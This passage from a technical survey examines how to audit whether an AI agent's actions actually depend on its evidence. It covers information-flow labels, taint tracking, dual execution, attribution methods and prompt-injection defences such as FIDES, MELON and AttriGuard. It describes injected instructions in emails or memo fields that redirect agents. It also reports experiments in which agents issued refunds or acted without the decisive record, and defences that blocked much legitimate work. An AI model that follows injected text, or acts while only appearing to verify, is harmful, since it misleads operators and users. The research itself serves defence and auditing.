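Denning's rules describe how to pass labels along. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, instead defined the result that such rules should guarantee, which they called noninterference. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. To state this precisely, take any history w of commands and delete every command from group G, leaving the shorter history p(w). G does not interfere with user u if, for every w,

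output to u after w = output to u after p(w)

For a program that reads one record, noninterference means the output is the same for every value of the record, which is the opposite of dependence. Chong, in lecture slides on information flow, traces the definition to Cohen's 1976 work on "strong dependency", in which information flows from A to B when B depends on A. In the notation used for the refund agent, noninterference means D = 0 for every pair of possible records. An auditor wants to show that D is large for one pair, "duplicate" and "not duplicate".

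Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, showed how a compiler could check a program for forbidden flows before it ever ran. Their main theorem is that the compiler certifies a program only if the program is secure. The converse is false. Their counterexample is a program in which z may not flow to y:

```
if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

The assignment can never run, because x cannot be both zero and nonzero, so the program is harmless. The compiler rejects it anyway, because its text contains a route from z to y. No compiler could get every case right, because that would require deciding whether any given calculation ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. Goguen and Meseguer made a similar complaint about flow analyses, which chain together everything that "potentially flows" and so include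 many cases that cannot occur.

### Labels in an agent's conversation

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language model agents with FIDES, a system designed to stop indirect prompt injection. FIDES labels each message, tool call and tool result. The simplest labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", but a label can also be the set of people who might have written the data, in which case the join of two labels is their union.

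FIDES handles ordinary tool results much as Denning would, but it has no rule for what happens inside the model. In a program, a tracker can determine that total came only from amount and fee, but a model's reply comes from the whole conversation, and Costa and colleagues know of no precise way to pass labels through it. Their basic design therefore keeps one running label for the conversation, joins each new message's label to it, and gives every reply the running label. The earliest secure systems worked the same way. Denning and Denning describe mechanisms that ignored a program's structure and required every input's label to permit a flow to every output, "even if some outputs depend on only a subset of the inputs".

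Suppose the refund agent runs under these rules, with labels that list the sources of the data:

| Step | Label on the step | Running label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Customer complains about charge C2 | {customer} | {customer} |
| Agent calls the lookup | {customer} | {customer} |
| Lookup returns the record | {customer, ledger} | {customer, ledger} |
| Agent issues the refund | {customer, ledger} | {customer, ledger} |
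| Agent sends a routine satisfaction survey | {customer, ledger} | {customer, ledger} |

After one lookup, every later action carries the ledger's mark, including a survey that the agent sends to everyone. The refund would carry the same mark if the agent had ignored the record, or if someone had replaced the model with a script that always pays refunds. Fenton's machine can restore the old label when a branch ends, but the agent's mark is never removed, because the record stays in the conversation and the model rereads it before each step.

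A policy then determines which labelled calls may run. For consequential actions, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring the call and all its arguments to be trusted. If the agent has read an untrusted email, FIDES blocks a payment even if the email had no bearing on it. This rule is sensible for security, and it worked in tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. There, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent with no policy checks, and none succeeded once the checks were added.

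The checks also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Without an attack, the basic agent's success rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in the chat tasks when FIDES enforced the policies. Over-tainting doesn't account for all of that loss, because more than 40% of the tasks in both groups require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads. The tests used GPT-4o, which is an old model, but a better one wouldn't change the basic agent's labels, because they don't depend on how the model interprets the text.

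Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It requires that if two databases agree on all their public data, they still agree on it after the sequence of steps that the agent took is run on both. The guarantee therefore covers data that moves through a given sequence of steps, but not information revealed by the agent's choice of steps. The proof also assumes a model that always gives the same reply to the same input. Full noninterference would be impractical because it would in effect ban publicly visible tool calls after any call that might have read a secret.

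A verification step exists to choose which path the agent takes. Suppose the agent writes "refunded" in a public file only when the record reads "duplicate". If the record reads "not duplicate", the agent writes nothing, so FIDES has no tool call to label and the file keeps its old label. Anyone who later finds the file unchanged can still infer something about the record. An action withheld because of a check can therefore leave no trace in the labels, like Denning's branch that never runs.

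### Hiding a result until the agent reads it

The full version of FIDES improves on one running label by keeping some results out of the conversation. When a tool returns data whose label would restrict the conversation further, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. The conversation takes on the data's label only if the model reads the variable by calling a tool named inspect.

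If the refund agent looks up C2 and then refunds "the amount stored in the variable", the amount carries the ledger's mark but the decision to call the refund tool does not. The record's contents set the amount without influencing whether to pay. For a real verification step, this would be clear evidence of failure, because the agent paid without reading the result of its check. The agent could still have responded to whether the lookup returned a record or an error, but not to whether the record said "duplicate".

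In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the transaction amounts and dates, which were labeled trusted, but the subject line was labeled untrusted and hidden in a variable. The agent judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password without opening the subject line. An auditor could establish from the labels, without re-running anything, that the text of the subject line played no part in that decision.

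If the agent had called inspect, the mark would have shown only that it had read the subject line. When tool results are hidden until the agent inspects them, the mark shows that the model read a result, rather than only that a tool returned it. It still doesn't show that the result affected the agent's action, because an agent can read a record and ignore it.

FIDES can also restrict what the agent reads. A second, isolated model with no tools reads the untrusted text and answers in a fixed format, such as true or false. If the refund agent sees only the answer to "is this charge a duplicate?", an instruction in the memo field cannot reach it word for word, though it might still cause the isolated model to answer wrongly. This partly provides the selective dependence that an operator wants. But Costa and colleagues did not evaluate the fixed formats, and the agent can ignore a true-or-false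 answer as easily as a whole record.

### Why a mark is weak evidence of use

A tracker that covers every kind of flow satisfies

influence ⇒ mark

which is the same statement as

no mark ⇒ no influence

That is what someone guarding a secret needs. An auditor checking that an agent used its evidence needs

mark ⇒ influence

and this doesn't follow. Consider a change to the second five-line program, so that it sets decision to "refund" in both branches. It looks up the record, tests the status, and pays every time. A cautious tracker would mark the decision, because the program assigns it inside a branch that depends on the record. The record has no influence at all. This program is an extreme case of the agent that refunds in 95% of runs after "duplicate" and 90% after "not duplicate".

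Finer tracking prevents some false marks. For instance, a compiler might notice that both branches contain the same word. But every such improvement has to preserve the security guarantee, so the analysis still adds the mark when it can't tell whether data had an effect. This is the right choice for protecting a secret, because a missed leak is worse than a false alarm. It is wrong for an audit, because a false mark can lead the auditor to conclude that an agent used its evidence when it didn't, and so to approve a check that doesn't work.

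A tracker restricted to explicit flows would apply taint marks more selectively, but it would under-taint, missing most of the influence on the decision to pay.

Costa and colleagues give one condition under which an agent must have used the data. They call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response are correct for every possible state of the database. An agent that never sees the contents of its tool results can complete only data-independent tasks. The refund task is not data-independent, because the right action after "duplicate" is wrong after "not duplicate". So if an agent gets both cases right every time, and the two cases are identical until the lookup returns, its action must depend on the result. An auditor can draw this conclusion without labels, but the auditor needs at least two runs with different records, so tracking a single run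 isn't enough.

### Counting the bits

A taint mark is either present or absent, so one obvious improvement is to measure how much information got through. Quantitative information flow does this, partly because noninterference is often too strict. As *Belief in Information Flow* points out, some programs must leak some secret information to work at all, so a policy might instead allow at most k bits to leak per run.

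A password checker is the standard example. It has to reveal something about the password, since a rejected guess rules out one possibility. If the password is a random 32-bit number, a program that prints it leaks 32 bits. A program that only reports whether one guess was right leaks about eight billionths of a bit on average. The usual measure is the mutual information between the secret E and the output A:

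I(E; A) = H(A) − H(A | E)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about the output, in bits, and H(A | E) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the secret. Unlike a taint mark, this quantity is zero for a program that pays in both branches. It also distinguishes agents that have identical labels:

| Refund rate after "duplicate" | Refund rate after "not duplicate" | D | Bits if half the records are duplicates | Bits if 95% are duplicates |
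|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | −0.85 | 0.62 | 0.13 |

The first two agents' scores differ by a factor of about 90 when half the records are duplicates, which is better than giving both the same score. But bits are an awkward unit for judging a check. The agent in the third row does the opposite of what it should, yet it scores as well as the first when half the records are duplicates. The first agent's score also falls by three quarters when nearly all the customers are honest, although the agent hasn't changed. The password checker is more extreme, because its output depends completely on whether the guess is right, yet it leaks almost nothing on average since a random guess is almost always wrong. A check that rarely fails also leaks little on average, but it may still be worth having for the one case in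 a thousand when it fails.

The size of the channel can also mislead. A refund amount of up to $655.35, counted in cents, can carry 16 bits from the record, while the decision to pay carries at most one. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept a true-or-false answer derived from untrusted text because it can carry only one bit of influence. One bit is very little for an attacker who wants to smuggle in instructions, but it is enough for a refund check.

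A limit of "at most k bits" again describes possible influence, but an auditor needs "at least k bits". Calculating the actual figure requires knowing how often the agent refunds after each result. An analyst can often work out these rates from the code of a short program, but for a language model they have to come from re-runs, and anyone who has the rates can calculate D directly.

### Running the program twice

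Dual execution is closer to what an auditor needs, because it tests for influence instead of following possible routes. *LDX* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2016), a system for ordinary programs, starts from the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, in which an event depends on an earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier one. LDX runs two copies of a program side by side, changes the source in one, and compares what they send to the sink.

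One example in the LDX paper is a payroll program that reads an employee's job title, calculates a pay rise and sends it over the network. The title is "staff" in the original run, and LDX changes it to "manager" in the copy. The two runs then take different branches and read different files. Code inserted by the compiler counts each run's progress, so LDX can tell when they have reached the same point again. When both reach the network call, the pay rises differ. The program never copied the title into the amount, so an explicit-flow tracker would miss the connection.

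LDX has to keep everything else the same to show that the change in title caused the difference. The altered copy therefore receives the original's clock readings and file contents wherever the two copies make the same request. On 22 programs, LDX found 340 sinks that depended on the source, while two taint trackers found 107 and 68. Kwon and colleagues report that all 340 were real. LDX slows programs by only about 6% on average, but Kwon, Wang and colleagues (2018) count the doubled use of processor and memory as a drawback.

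Dual execution gives the opposite guarantee from taint analysis. If changing only the source changes the output, the source influenced it, but an unchanged output shows only that this one alteration made no difference. For deterministic programs, dual execution largely closes the gap that taint analysis leaves. If the program that pays in both branches is run with "duplicate" and then with "not duplicate", the two identical payments show that this difference in the record doesn't matter.

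The choice of alteration is a problem because LDX is designed to detect a particular kind of dependence. Kwon and colleagues call a dependence strong if every change to the source changes the output, and weak if many values of the source give the same output. They target strong dependences because these let an attacker work backwards from the output to the secret. LDX therefore changes values by the smallest step, which is guaranteed to reveal any strong dependence but may miss a weak one. Suppose a program refunds any duplicate charge of up to $100. Raising a duplicate charge from $49.99 to $50.00 doesn't change the decision to refund it, but raising it to $150 would.

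Nearly every useful check is weak in this sense. A refund agent should pay on thousands of different records, whatever the date or the customer's name, as long as the charge is a duplicate and meets the other conditions. An auditor therefore has to choose alterations based on the refund policy instead of LDX's rule. Kwon and colleagues quote a 2010 study by Bao and colleagues, which found that ignoring branches misses 80% of strong dependences. Tracking every branch misses none, but 45% of the dependences it reports are weak. Those weak dependences are mostly noise to a security analyst, but they would include most of the verification steps an auditor is looking for.

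### What changes with a language model

Taint tracking relies on a program having parts that the source does not affect. One could in principle track every calculation inside a language model, but in a standard transformer, the design behind most current models, the calculation of each new word uses all the earlier text in the conversation. Exact tracking would therefore put the record's mark on nearly everything the model wrote after reading it, and FIDES already starts by doing this. The model also has no if-statement that tests the record's status. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the branching as happening invisibly within the network's weights.

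Dual execution carries over to agents better, but it needs more runs. LDX can usually rely on a single altered run because it controls the program's sources of randomness. It couldn't do this for a download program that made live internet connections, and the number of dependent sinks varied between 813 and 834 over 100 repetitions. A language model that samples its words adds this kind of variation at every step, so the test has to compare rates over many runs, as D does.

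Matching up the two runs is also harder. LDX needs the program's source code to tell where two branches meet again. A refund agent that reads "not duplicate" might look up another charge, question the customer or give up, and there is no fixed point at which its run rejoins the original. Systems such as CaMeL are an exception because they have the model write its plan as ordinary code. For other agents, an auditor can compare either the next tool call or the outcome after some number of steps. The two comparisons can give different results, because an agent might respond to "not duplicate" by asking one question and then pay anyway.

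Labels and re-runs are still worth combining, because tracking labels takes much less compute than re-running the agent. If FIDES kept the record in a variable and the agent paid without opening it, no re-run is needed to show that the decision did not depend on the record's contents. Re-runs are useful when the agent did read the record, because every later action then carries the same label, whether or not it depended on those contents.

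## Tracing which source influenced an action

After the refund agent reads the charge record, a label tracker marks everything the agent does next. Attribution methods are meant to be more selective. They estimate how much each part of the conversation contributed to a particular action. Some compare texts or use another model to judge this, and others remove part of the conversation and measure what changes.

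### Matching text, then asking a judge

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which audits finished traces and tries to identify the source behind each sensitive action. It starts with a provenance graph in which each node is a tool call and each edge is labeled with the data's source and a confidence score. If the agent saves data to long-term memory, NeuroTaint stores the label with it. For example, if an agent saved a confidential revenue forecast on Monday and copied the figure into a report on Thursday, the graph would still connect the two.

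When the agent takes a sensitive action, NeuroTaint compares the action's arguments with every source that the graph connects to it. It runs up to four comparisons, starting with the one that needs the least computation. It first looks for a random code it added earlier to the tool's output, then for overlapping text. To catch rewording, it converts both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. It normally flags a similarity of 0.60 or more. Finally, it splits long sources into chunks and compares each one separately, because comparing a whole web page at once can miss a single relevant sentence.

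A source can also influence an action that contains none of the source's content. An email announcing a new "policy" might lead an agent to forward later messages to an attacker, although the forwarded messages contain none of the email's text. If the text comparisons find no match, NeuroTaint replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and tests whether the agent would still have acted.

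Cai and colleagues define this kind of influence by what happens in an altered run, but NeuroTaint appears to have a language model predict the result instead of running the agent again. The model receives the original and altered histories and judges whether the agent "would still invoke" the action. It answers true or false, with a confidence score and a reason. In one example, the paper describes the system as re-querying the agent, which would be a real re-run. However, the printed prompt, the answer format and the cost figures for an "auditor-side LLM" all suggest that the result is predicted.

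This matters for agents A and B, which have the same trace although only A responds to the record. A judge that reads the trace gets the same input for both, so it can't tell them apart. It will probably conclude that neither would have paid without the record, because a sensible agent wouldn't. Re-running each agent with an altered record would show which one responds to it.

NeuroTaint probably wouldn't use the judge for this refund. A refund of $49.99 on charge C2 repeats two values from the record, so the text comparisons would find a match and the audit would stop there. NeuroTaint would correctly report that content from the record reached the refund call, but it wouldn't have tested whether the record affected the decision to pay.

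Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, attacker-controlled content is supposed to reach or influence a sensitive action. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, the label-tracking system. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real flows that a detector finds.

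The gap between the two systems is hard to interpret. FIDES had a lower F1 here than a detector that ignores the trace and flags every scenario, which would score 0.667 (precision 0.5, recall 1). It missed 92 of the 200 flows and raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, whereas a cautious tracker should flag too much. How Cai and colleagues adapted FIDES to the benchmark may partly explain this.

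NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios where the source and the action were about the same topic but the action didn't draw on the source. These accounted for 14 of its 16 false alarms. Verification steps are much like these scenarios, because a record of charge C2 and a refund of charge C2 are about the same charge whether or not the agent used the record.

In the 40 scenarios built around influence without copied content, NeuroTaint found 37 of the flows. The labels came from the scenario designs, so this figure measures agreement with the designers' intent. When Cai and colleagues replaced the agent's model, GPT-4.1 mini, with Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall across the benchmark fell from 0.935 to 0.547. They suggest that stronger models stop some attacks before the sensitive action. Those runs may have had no flow to find, but they still counted as misses.

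### Keeping only the messages that mattered

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) uses attribution to stop the labels on inputs from spreading to every output. Suppose a web search returns a trusted page that gives New York's population as 8.4 million and an untrusted page that says about 8 million, and the model answers "8.4 million". An ordinary tracker would label the answer untrusted because the untrusted page was in the conversation. Siddiqui and colleagues instead measure how likely the model would be to write the same answer from the trusted page alone. If that is nearly as likely as with both pages, they discard the untrusted page, run the model again on the trusted one, and return the new answer with a trusted label.

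They measure likelihood by perplexity, which is lower when the model finds a text more predictable. For a response of m tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₘ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(−1/m)

The method may discard a group of documents if doing so raises the perplexity of the original response by at most a chosen tolerance, λ. It tests groups defined by their labels because testing every subset would take too long.

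The second run makes the method safe because the model answers without seeing the discarded sources. If the perplexity test wrongly discards an important source, the new answer may be worse, but it can't depend on that source. The remaining sources may or may not have influenced the answer.

On 64 questions with 14 documents each, the method identified exactly the right sets of documents 86% of the time. When Siddiqui and colleagues instead asked the larger of two Llama 2 models which documents had mattered, it was right 13% of the time. The method did worse on news articles. With the smaller model, it relaxed the label in 57% of the cases where that was possible, and 23% of those relaxations dropped a label that the answer needed. These are old models, and in most tests the researchers scored a correct answer from the dataset instead of one the model had written. The results are therefore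 better evidence of which documents make a correct answer likely than of what led a model to its own answer.

Some questions had more than one correct set of documents. In one example, a model could answer from documents A, B and C or from A and D, and the method is meant to return both sets. This is a sensible way to handle redundant evidence, but it only identifies which documents would have been enough, so it can't establish which ones the model used.

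Perplexity is also a poor measure of a decision because it averages over the whole response. Suppose the agent writes a 40-token message, and deleting the record cuts the probability of the word "refunded" from 0.95 to 0.10 while leaving every other token's probability unchanged. The perplexity rises by only about 6%. A tolerance loose enough to ignore small changes in wording could also ignore this change to the word that states the decision. An auditor would do better to score the decision separately.

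DAPLab's *GIF* (2026) replaces coarse trusted and untrusted labels with a measure of how strong an influence is.

### Defences that look for unwanted dependence

Defences against prompt injection test for the same kind of influence, but they treat it as a reason to block an action. An auditor hopes to find that the refund depended on the record, whereas a defender wants to rule out that an instruction hidden in the record caused it.

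*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) re-runs the agent with the same untrusted text but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content and following any instructions in it. If the agent makes much the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results, and MELON stops the agent. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which Costa and colleagues also used, MELON cut the average success rate of attacks from 16.1% to 0.24%. It also cut the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 80.4% to 68.0% and roughly doubled the number of model calls.

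MELON would probably raise no alarm on an honest refund. A record marked "duplicate" contains no instruction, so the agent has no reason to pay when nobody has asked for a refund. The record can still be necessary for the refund. MELON tests whether the tool results are *sufficient* for the action without the user's request, whereas a verification result should be necessary but not sufficient. All nine of MELON's false alarms with GPT-4o came from tasks where the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website, so the tool result did determine the action, with the user's permission.

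*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the user's request unchanged but rewrites each tool result to weaken its commands while keeping its facts. It turns structured data into plain sentences, changes "you should send the report" into a statement that the text contains that instruction, and tones down claims that one step requires another. It then re-runs the agent for only the next step, with its past actions unchanged. If the agent doesn't produce an equivalent call, AttriGuard blocks the original.

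The quantity they want to estimate is the *control effect* of the tool results on a call c:

CE(c) = log P(c | original results) − log P(c | results with commands weakened)

If an instruction in the memo field raises the probability of a refund from 0.05 to 0.95, the control effect is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard only checks whether the call reappears.

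AttriGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set when tested with four models, and it lowered ordinary performance by about 3%. Attackers who knew how it worked and could optimise against it succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5. *CausalArmor* (2026) also builds a prompt-injection guardrail on causal attribution.

He et al. allow for legitimate dependence on what the agent reads. In their example, a user asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob otherwise. The page's language should determine which of them gets the email, but nothing on the page should be able to redirect it to Carol. An operator wants similar behavior from the refund agent, which should respond to the charge's status and ignore orders in the memo field.

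AttriGuard tests only the second half of that requirement. The rewriting should keep the word "duplicate", so agents A and B would both propose the refund again and pass. To test the first half, an auditor could use the same replay procedure but change the fact instead of the wording.

### Deleting one source, or every combination

The simplest attribution score is the fall in an action's probability when an experimenter deletes one source. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, combine deletion with a method that follows the order of the agent's steps. They reveal the history to the model one step at a time and record the log-probability of the final action after each step. Each step's score is the increase in log-probability when that step is added. Within high-scoring steps, they score each sentence by how much the action's probability falls without it, plus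 how well the sentence supports the action on its own.

In one of their examples, a customer service agent issues a refund when the customer has only asked about a late delivery. Attribution traces the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. Nothing in the run would count as an error, so a tool that looks for failed steps would miss the problem.

Scores based on order can credit the wrong step. If the ledger and the payment processor's log both show a duplicate, the one the agent read first gets all the credit. These scores can also credit the agent's own messages instead of the evidence. In another case, a user reported heavy rain and the agent moved a delivery from the front door to the garage. The highest-scoring step was the agent's own memory update, which repeated the user's report. Similarly, if the refund agent writes "I'll refund C2" before making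 the call, that sentence will make the call much more likely, whatever led the agent to write it.

Qian and colleagues tested their method on nine runs by Llama 3.1 70B. In 94% of tests, the top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had picked as a likely influence, compared with 83% for simple deletion. These percentages measure agreement with people who had read the trace. That is useful for finding relevant passages, but an agent that ignores its evidence can still leave a trace that looks reasonable to a reader. The method also gave high scores to some odd sentences. When an agent wrongly answered "Belarus" to a research question, statements that it still hadn't found the answer were among the more influential.

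Deleting one source at a time fails when sources are redundant, as with the ledger and the processor's log. Shapley values, which come from game theory, address this by considering every combination. For n sources, let v(S) be the probability of the action when only the sources in set S are present. The Shapley value of source i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't already contain i.

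The ledger and the log can be added in only two orders. When the ledger comes first, it raises the refund rate from 0.10 to 0.95, and the log then adds nothing. When the log comes first, the contributions are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each source (0.85 + 0)/2 = 0.425.

Now compare an agent that pays only when both sources show a duplicate:

| | Either source is enough | Both are needed |
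|---|---|---|
| Refund rate with neither source | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Refund rate with the ledger only | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Refund rate with the log only | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Refund rate with both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Deletion score of each source | 0 | 0.85 |
| Shapley value of each source | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Interaction | −0.85 | +0.85 |

The Shapley values are the same for both agents, so an auditor who reports only those values would miss that the agents carry very different risks. A fraudster who can forge one record can get a refund from the agent in the left-hand column, but would have to forge both records to get one from the other agent. Deletion scores distinguish the two agents, and so does the interaction, which is v(both) − v(ledger) − v(log) + v(neither). A negative interaction means that the sources can substitute for each other, and a positive one means that they work together.

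Shapley values also take many runs to compute. Eight sources have 256 combinations, so running each combination 20 times would take 5,120 runs. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) reduces this by sampling combinations, which takes about 130 runs for eight tools with one run per combination. It scores tools by removing them and measuring how much the agent's final answer changes. In one test, the expected tool, such as a calculator for an arithmetic question, scored highest for six of seven prompts.

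AgentSHAP is useful for deciding which tools an agent needs, but it doesn't test how the agent responds to their results. If an agent pays whenever it has looked something up, AgentSHAP would give the lookup tool a high score even if the agent ignored every result. Horovicz also measures change by the similarity between embeddings of the answers, which is risky for refunds because "I have refunded $49.99" and "I have not refunded $49.99" are very similar sentences with opposite consequences.

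### Changing only the stated source

An experimenter can also leave a statement in place and change how much authority it has. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this method in 450 tasks where the agent had to choose its next action. Each task already contained enough valid evidence to determine the right choice. The researchers added one statement and labelled it as coming from either a trusted current source or an untrusted external one, keeping its wording and position the same. Some statements supported the right choice, such as "C3100 requests an item exchange", and others competed with it, such as an instruction to cancel the order.

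Across five open-weight models, changing the source label changed the audited part of the action in 5.4% of competing cases and 1.7% of supporting ones. The rate for competing cases ranged from 0.8% for Qwen3-4B to 15.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. When the label on a competing statement changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of choices went from wrong to right and 1.2% went from right to wrong.

The valid evidence was often strong enough to decide the action whatever the label said, so a figure as low as 5.4% doesn't mean that the models mostly overlooked the label. The label's effect was clearer in the models' probabilities. On a log-odds scale, a competing statement lowered the score for the right choice by 2.08 when it was labeled trusted and by 1.10 when it was labeled untrusted. The models discounted untrusted statements but didn't ignore them, and their error rate rose from 6.7% without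 the added statement to 9.5% with an untrusted competing one.

One piece of evidence can hide the influence of another, and deleting the first can reveal it. In a baggage task, the current user had authorised two bags, but the prompt also included an old preference for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When Liao and colleagues deleted the current authorisation, it chose four, and when they also deleted the old preference, it chose two again. Deleting only the old preference would probably have shown no effect. The same pattern, in which the action went from right to wrong and back to right, appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 such comparisons. In 24.6%, once a valid piece of evidence was deleted, the action depended on whether the unauthorised statements were still in the prompt. Some of the shortened prompts no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer, so the 24.6% includes cases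 where the model was partly guessing.

Liao and colleagues also calculated interactions for every combination of eight pieces of context. They avoided thousands of re-runs by reading the probability of a fixed answer directly from the models. A measure based on these interactions predicted which actions would change with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler measure based on the size of the score change reached 0.85. Combining the two improved prediction only slightly, to 0.87, though the interactions can help identify which pieces of context act together.

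The audit scores the choice of tool and each argument separately, so it could score the decision to issue a refund separately from the copied amount. But the source labels in this experiment were only words in a prompt. A real agent receives tool results, user messages and stored memories through different channels, and it might respond to those channels differently than it does to labels.

### What deletion does to the input

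Deleting a tool result can leave the model with a conversation unlike any it has seen, in which a lookup ran and returned nothing. The model might repeat the call, stop, or do something arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem when they removed the user's request without replacing it. The model sometimes treated the tool results as examples to imitate and made unrelated calls. In one test, attacks succeeded 2.70% of the time when they simply removed the request and 0.95% when they replaced it with a neutral task. Qian and colleagues' test of a single sentence on its own gives the model an even stranger input, since it has to predict a tool call with almost none of the run in its context.

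A placeholder makes the conversation look more normal, but it adds information. For a refund agent, "No relevant information found" suggests that the charge doesn't exist, which is a good reason not to pay. Suppose the agent refunds at these rates:

| What the model sees after the lookup | Refund rate | Difference from "duplicate" |
|---|---|---|
| "duplicate" | 0.95 | — |
| Result deleted | 0.60 | 0.35 |
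| "No relevant information found" | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| "not duplicate" | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The record seems to matter a lot in the deletion and placeholder tests because the agent looks for some record before it pays. But it pays almost as readily when the record contradicts the customer. Only the last row, which covers that case, tests whether the check can stop a mistaken refund.

Deleting a source can also miss its influence, because the evidence may remain elsewhere in the conversation. If the agent wrote "the ledger confirms the duplicate" after its lookup, that sentence is still there when the experimenter deletes the ledger entry. Replaying past actions word for word, as AttriGuard does, carries the same risk. Deleting the sentence too would remove part of the agent's own reasoning, so the score would no longer measure the effect of the ledger entry alone. A cleaner test is to change the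 lookup result when it arrives and have the agent regenerate everything after it.

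## Experiments that withhold or falsify tool results

The most direct test of whether an agent's action depends on a tool result is to change the result and let the agent continue. Several research groups did this in 2026 and found opposite failures. Some agents acted as if the result hadn't changed, and others accepted results they had good grounds to doubt.

### Removing or reversing a decisive record

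Lin and colleagues, who built SafeActBench to score traces, also altered the evidence in 43 of its single-action cases. In the original version of each case, the records justify the action. In the withheld version, one decisive record is unavailable. In the contradicted version, which exists for 22 of the cases, a changed field violates a condition for the action. The task and tools stay the same, and the agent should not act in either altered version.

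The agents tested were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in the harness associated with its model family. Withholding the decisive record cut the probability of acting by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, and contradicting the record cut it by 54.5 to 70.0 points. The agents were therefore clearly sensitive to the evidence, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of completed runs in which the record was missing.

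These agents had usually tried to find the record. In 65 of the 66 runs that ended in an action without it, the agent called the affected tool. DeepSeek also called that tool more often when the record was missing, 2.57 times per run compared with 1.12 when it was present. Lin and colleagues warn that the calls may have concerned other records, and that the agent may not have seen that the record was missing before it acted.

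Two follow-ups kept the record unavailable but changed how the agent learned about the rest of the evidence. In one, the agent received the relevant tool responses as a package. In the other, the requester stated that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory. One might expect this reassurance to make agents more willing to act, but it had the opposite effect:

| Actions in 43 cases | Record withheld | Evidence supplied as a package | Requester vouches for the record |
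|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23 | 18 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 23 | 13 | 6 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a requester's conflicting claim than to missing evidence alone, but the experiment doesn't show why. The claim might have drawn the agents' attention to the gap, or it might have looked like attempted fraud, since the requester was vouching for a record that nobody could find. A version in which the requester mentions the record without vouching for it would help separate these explanations.

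Other prompts had no clear effect on how often the agents acted. They still acted in 20 or 21 of the 43 cases after an explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety. Adding irrelevant records to the package led to about one more information call per run but no clear change in how often the agents acted, so more searching is a poor sign of more caution.

Each altered version ran only once per case, so the confidence intervals reflect differences between cases and not how much one case would vary if repeated. A run without an action isn't necessarily a correct refusal, because the agent may have stopped for another reason or produced an invalid output. The main result held up in a second harness, where DeepSeek showed the same average reductions. GLM's were somewhat smaller, but the difference was well within the uncertainty.

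### Evidence that agents obtain and don't use

An agent that acts when a decisive record is missing may also make little use of that record when it's there. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that store experience from past tasks and consult it in later ones actually use it. The experience was either raw, meaning the step-by-step record of an earlier success, or condensed, meaning a short lesson that a model had drawn from earlier runs.

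Zhao and colleagues emptied the stored text, shuffled its steps, swapped in experience from unrelated tasks, or replaced the lessons with strings such as "%$#&". Changing the raw records usually lowered the agents' success rate substantially, while changing the lessons mostly made little difference. This gap remained across six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

The results were odder in ReasoningBank, a framework that gives the agent only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant or meaningless text barely lowered it. The agents apparently benefited from having some text there, whatever it contained. An experimenter who only deleted the lessons would have concluded that the agents were using them.

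Task success is an imprecise measure of dependence, however, because an agent could take different steps after reading a corrupted lesson and still succeed. Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for the pattern: the lessons are often vague, models favour the immediate context over retrieved text, and some tasks need only what the model already knows. The first and third might make it reasonable for an agent to ignore the lessons.

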